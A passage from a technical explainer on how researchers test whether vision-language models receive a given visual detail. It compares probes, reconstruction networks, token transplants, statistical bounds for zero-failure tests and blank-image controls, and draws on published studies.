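3. Probes trained to find the detail in the model's vectors fail.
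4. A network trained to reconstruct the encoder's output from what the language model receives fails to recover the detail.
5. The model answers questions about the detail wrongly.

Exactly equal embeddings prove that the model can't tell the two images apart. A sensitivity bound can also prove this, but the known bounds for large language models are usually too loose to use. Failed probes, failed reconstructions and wrong answers don't prove that a detail is missing, because each can occur when the embedding contains it.

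Probes rank highest of these because they are trained to detect the detail itself. A reconstruction network has to recover everything at once, so it may get the handle wrong while doing well on the table. Wrong answers rank lowest because a model can receive a detail and not use it, as with the blue bananas that models called yellow. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem across vision-centred tasks, where the tested models often did no better than chance although their vision encoders had suitable representations. Probing every layer gave about the same accuracy as probing the encoder alone, so the information was not lost on its way through the model.

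An experiment by Zhang shows how far these measures can disagree. The model received two images with the same four squiggles in different places and had to say which squiggle in the second image matched a marked one in the first. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Measure | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 31% | 41% |
| Probe where the model gives its answer | 36% | 64% |
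| Trained comparison of the vectors for the marked shapes | 100% | 100% |

The comparison in the last row shows that the information about the squiggles was not missing, although the first two figures alone might suggest that the smaller model could barely see them. The comparison is a poor measure of what the model can do, because the researcher specified where the shapes were, and because the squiggles are exact copies, so the result mostly reflects what was in the images.

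### Why a probe can fail

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a precise account of what a probe measures. Let S be the side the mug is on, Z the vectors, and 𝒱 the family of predictors that the researcher allows, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about S that remains after using the best predictor in the family is

H_𝒱(S | Z) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log f(S | Z)

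where f(S | Z) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the true side. Write H_𝒱(S) for the uncertainty when the predictor doesn't receive Z. The usable information is the difference:

I_𝒱(Z → S) = H_𝒱(S) − H_𝒱(S | Z)

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be zero even when Z determines S completely. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain the sender's plans in full but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

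The same can happen when Z is just two numbers, a and b. Suppose each is +1 or −1 equally often, and the mug is on the left exactly when they have the same sign. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, minimizes its average loss by giving "left" a probability of 50% for every photograph, so the usable information is 0. A network that multiplies a by b can always identify the side, so the usable information is 1 bit.

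Processing can therefore create usable information, although by the data processing inequality it can't create mutual information. A language model has dozens of layers in which to do this. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that on segmentation tasks, which involve identifying the object each part of an image belongs to, the information that probes could read rose through the first two-thirds of the language model. A probe on the connector's output would have underestimated the information in it. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) limited how much the visual representations of three CLIP-based models could take in from their context, and found that the language models largely compensated.

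A successful probe can show that the information is present in the embedding, but only if it relies on the image. It might instead have learned which answers are common or picked up a cue in the question. Zhang retrained some probes with shuffled labels and counted the originals only if they beat the retrained versions by at least 5 percentage points. In another check, replacing both images with plain grey lowered the probe's accuracy to 31.5% or less.

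### Reconstruction and loss in the connector

Even if the encoder keeps the mug's position, the connector can still lose it. Let D be the coin toss that decides which image of a pair the model receives, X the image, U the encoder's patch features and V the connector's output. The total loss has two parts:

I(D; X) − I(D; V) = [I(D; X) − I(D; U)] + [I(D; U) − I(D; V)]

The first bracket is the loss in the encoder and the second is the loss in the connector. For a single pair, each loss is either 0 or 1 bit. If the encoder's features for the two images differ in even one number, the encoder has kept the bit, and the connector loses it only if its two outputs are exactly equal.

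*Lost in Embeddings* measures losses in the connector across many images. The three models it covers differ in how much room their connectors have:

| Model | Numbers before the connector | Numbers after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 589,824 | 2,359,296 |
| Idefics2 | 663,552 | 262,144 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 737,280 | 516,096 |

One of its two measures is neighbour overlap. For each image, the researchers listed the k most similar images before and after the connector, then calculated the share that appeared on both lists. With k = 3 and two images in common, the overlap is 67%. Overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, and LLaVA's highest was 61.6%, at k = 100. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90% of its neighbours.

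Neighbour overlap can be low even when no information is lost. Among the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. Multiplying every first coordinate by 10 moves the second point to (10, 0) and makes the third the nearest, but dividing those coordinates by 10 restores the original points. The study's results on bird photographs also suggest this. The researchers searched for other photographs of the same species and counted how often one was among the five nearest images. After the connector, this share fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. For Qwen2.5-VL it rose from 11.7% to 26.4%, even though its connector had by far the lowest neighbour overlap.

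The other measure is reconstruction. The researchers trained a network f to recover the encoder's features from the connector's output and measured the squared error for each patch (i, j):

‖U(i, j) − f(V)(i, j)‖²

On MS-COCO photographs, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. The advantage over neighbour overlap is that the errors can be mapped onto the picture. In one photograph, LLaVA misread the fifth number, an 8, as 18, and the patches showing that number were among the ten with the largest errors.

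The figure for Qwen2.5-VL probably reflects a failure of the reconstruction network. The researchers rescaled the features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so if the error is an average per number, always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's average error was 1.069 on all five image collections, which suggests that the network learned almost nothing, even though the connector's output clearly contained a lot of information about birds.

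The choice of reconstruction network also made a large difference for LLaVA. On photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, a simple three-layer network had an error of 0.050, while a larger transformer had an error of 0.237 on the same tokens. Trying only the transformer would have made the loss look almost five times as large. *Lost in Embeddings* acknowledges that it can't separate loss in the connector from weaknesses of the reconstruction network.

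A low average error doesn't show that a detail survived. If a mug's handle covers 6 of 576 patches, those patches make up only about 1% of the average, so the network could miss the handle completely and still score well.

### The transplant test

A transplant shows whether the model uses the information that probes and reconstructions can recover from the vectors. The researcher runs the model on x, replaces some or all of x's visual tokens with those from y, and checks whether the answer now fits y. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) defines the swap for a single layer, with the text tokens and the decoding procedure unchanged.

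Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, did this with everyday photographs and their mirror images. They measured how much of the difference between the two normal runs the swap reproduced:

belief shift = (Pₓ − P_swap) / (Pₓ − P_y)

Here Pₓ, P_y and P_swap are the probabilities of the correct answer for x when the model runs on x, when it runs on y, and after the swap. If that answer is "left", with a probability of 90% on x, 10% on y and 18% after the swap, the belief shift is (0.90 − 0.18)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.9. The transplanted tokens therefore account for most of the difference between the two runs.

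The effect of a swap depends on the layer. Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, but this faded in later ones, where swapping the text tokens changed the answer instead. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found the same for questions about left and right, using flipped photographs from several collections, including What'sUp. By the middle layers, the model had copied the positions into the vectors for the words of the question, and swapping the image tokens after that no longer changed the answer. Swapping only the last token can leave the answer unchanged even when the visual difference matters. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried it on their blue bananas, it changed 0 to 1% of the answers from the visible colour to the expected one. A swap that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that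 the visual difference doesn't matter, unless it is made at the input and covers every entry.

In the positive-control pair, the handles reach the model, so the answers for x and y should differ. Replacing all the visual tokens in x's run with y's should reproduce the run on y exactly. If the probabilities don't match those for y, something else about the image must be reaching the model by a hidden route. The researcher can also put x's own tokens back into x's run, as Du and colleagues did, because any change would then come from a fault in the procedure.

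The belief shift is undefined for the certified pair, because Pₓ and P_y are equal and the denominator is zero. It is unreliable even when they are close. When Kang and colleagues changed an image's colours instead of mirroring it, they got values from about −20 to 20, although a colour change shouldn't affect an answer about position. For nearly identical pairs, it is better to report the probabilities themselves.

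Salazar and colleagues used only pairs for which the model answered correctly about both images. This filter suits a study of how visual information travels, but here it would exclude the pairs in which the information might be missing.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose the researcher makes 300 pairs by the same recipe, and none of them shows any difference in the answer probabilities. Some pairs made this way could still leak the difference, perhaps because an unusual file triggers another scaling method. If a share π of all such pairs leaks, and the test catches every leak, the chance of finding none in n independent pairs is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an upper limit for the rate of side effects in a medical trial by setting this chance equal to 5%:

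(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, and so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this gives 0.99%. Since log 0.05 is close to −3, and log(1 − π) is close to −π when π is small, the limit is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 pairs. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. The formula also works for the check with people. If 20 out of 20 see the handle on the correct side, the share of similar people who would see it there could still be as low as 86%.

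The trials have to be independent. If a machine always gives the same output for a pair, running that pair 300 times counts as a single trial, and the upper limit is 95%. Even 300 different pairs provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials if they all come from one photograph with slightly different handles.

The test must also be able to detect a leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no side effects. Here, the positive controls measure how often the test detects a difference that reaches the model. If it does so in only half of those pairs, the upper limit doubles to about 2%. This assumes that leaks are as easy to detect as the plainly drawn handles, but a faint leak may well be harder to detect.

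A researcher who has compared a pair's tensors directly does not need this arithmetic, which is for pairs or requests that nobody has inspected.

### Missing, blank and unrelated images

Removing the image takes much less work than certifying a pair, and it is enough for some purposes. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 85.1% of questions about spatial relations in natural photographs with the image and 26.4% without it, so the model needs the images for these questions. But the comparison can't show which part of the image matters, because it removes the whole image at once.

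| Control | What stays the same for the model | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The question | There are no visual tokens, and the model may respond to that |
| Blank image | The question and usually the number of visual tokens | The objects, table and lighting disappear |
| Random noise | The question and usually the number of visual tokens | The tokens are unlike those of any photograph |
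| Unrelated photograph | The question and the natural look of the input | The question may not fit the picture |
| Certified pair | Everything | Nothing, though people may see an artificial pattern |

An unnatural input can also change how a model works. Salazar and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL-4B names an object in a photograph, it normally reads the answer directly from the image tokens. Swapping the text tokens between two photographs made almost no difference. But when they replaced the photograph with noise and inserted text-token vectors from a run on the original, the model named 82% of the objects in natural photographs correctly. The text tokens already contained enough information, but the model relied on them only when the image tokens were useless. An experiment with noise can therefore reveal an ability that the model doesn't normally use.

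*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) compared several replacements for the visual signals inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Zeros and random noise reduced performance more than the average visual signal did, especially on science questions, so some of the damage came from the strange input rather than the loss of visual detail. Signals from randomly chosen real images sometimes worked about as well as the average, but the results varied with the image. Earlier, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaced noise with a second real image, such as a goat paired with a puppy. Such a pair avoids unnatural inputs, but the two images differ in many ways.

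A certified pair avoids these problems because the model's input doesn't change. But certified pairs can test only a narrow range of differences. Pairs made by scaling differ only in fine patterns, and pairs made by cropping differ only near the edges. A model may behave differently when the encoder loses a detail in an ordinary photograph.

Searching for pairs by similarity introduces a different bias. MMVP includes only pairs that were close in CLIP and far apart in DINOv2, so details that both encoders lose would rarely produce a pair. Differences in details that CLIP represents strongly are also rare, because they push the similarity below the threshold. The nine visual patterns in MMVP therefore describe where these two encoders disagree, and their frequencies can't be used to estimate how often a model lacks a detail in everyday use. To get a fairer sample, one could list differences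 that matter to users, such as position, number and text, and then find or build pairs of each kind.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't certify that a closed model receives the same information from both images, because they don't know which encoders it contains, how it scales or tiles an image, or whether a tool reopens the original file. The company can also change any of this without notice. Outsiders can only test the model's behaviour, which can show that the difference between the images reached the model but can't show that it didn't.

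The company could certify pairs itself by returning a fingerprint with each answer. The fingerprint would be a short code computed from all the numbers at every point where visual input enters the model. Matching fingerprints would be very strong evidence that the inputs were identical, as long as outsiders trust the company to include everything.

Outsiders can also create their own bottleneck by writing a small program that halves each photograph before uploading it. If they give it the two pictures with the striped handles, and it writes both files with the same name and metadata, the uploads will be identical bit for bit. The company's system then can't recover which cup had the handle, whatever it does with the image. The researcher can study how the closed model answers, and how confidently, when it lacks a detail that people can see in the originals. The model's own encoder plays no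 part in losing that detail, so the test doesn't show which details the encoder misses.
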